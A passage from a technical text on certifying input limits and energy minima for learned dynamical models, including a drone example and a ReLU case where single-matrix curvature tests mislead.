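holds all around the boundary, and the smallest value of the right side there is the certified limit on the input. For a single state with H(z) = z²/2, R = r and G = 1, the model is dz/dt = −rz + u. The boundary is at |z| = √(2ε), and the limit is r√(2ε). This is exact, because any larger constant input drives the state out.

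The certificate covers the learned model, which in one experiment has 12 dimensions and describes a small drone. It extends to a system with an additional velocity error only if that error has a known bound, and this bound lowers the limit on u.

Like Wei and colleagues, Betteti and colleagues use an ordinary gradient in the barrier condition, since H is continuously differentiable. They require ∇H to be only locally Lipschitz, however, so ∇H can have kinks of its own. The curvature of H at such a point is then a set of matrices, the generalised Jacobian of ∇H. This matters for proving that a point z\* with ∇H(z\*) = 0 is an isolated minimum. If every matrix in the set is positive definite (wᵀDw > 0 for every nonzero vector w), the vector mean value theorem gives

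∇H(z)·(z − z\*) = (z − z\*)·D(z − z\*) > 0

for all z ≠ z\* close enough to z\*, with D an average of nearby generalised Jacobians. The energy then rises in every direction from z\*.

Testing one matrix isn't enough to show that a point is a minimum. The energy H(z) = z²/2 − σ(z)² has gradient z − 2σ(z), whose slope is 1 to the left of zero and −1 to the right. Software that sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0 returns a curvature of 1 there, which would indicate a minimum. But the energy falls to the right of zero, where H(z) = −z²/2. The full set of slopes of the gradient at zero, [−1, 1], contains negative numbers, so a test of the whole set correctly fails to certify a minimum.
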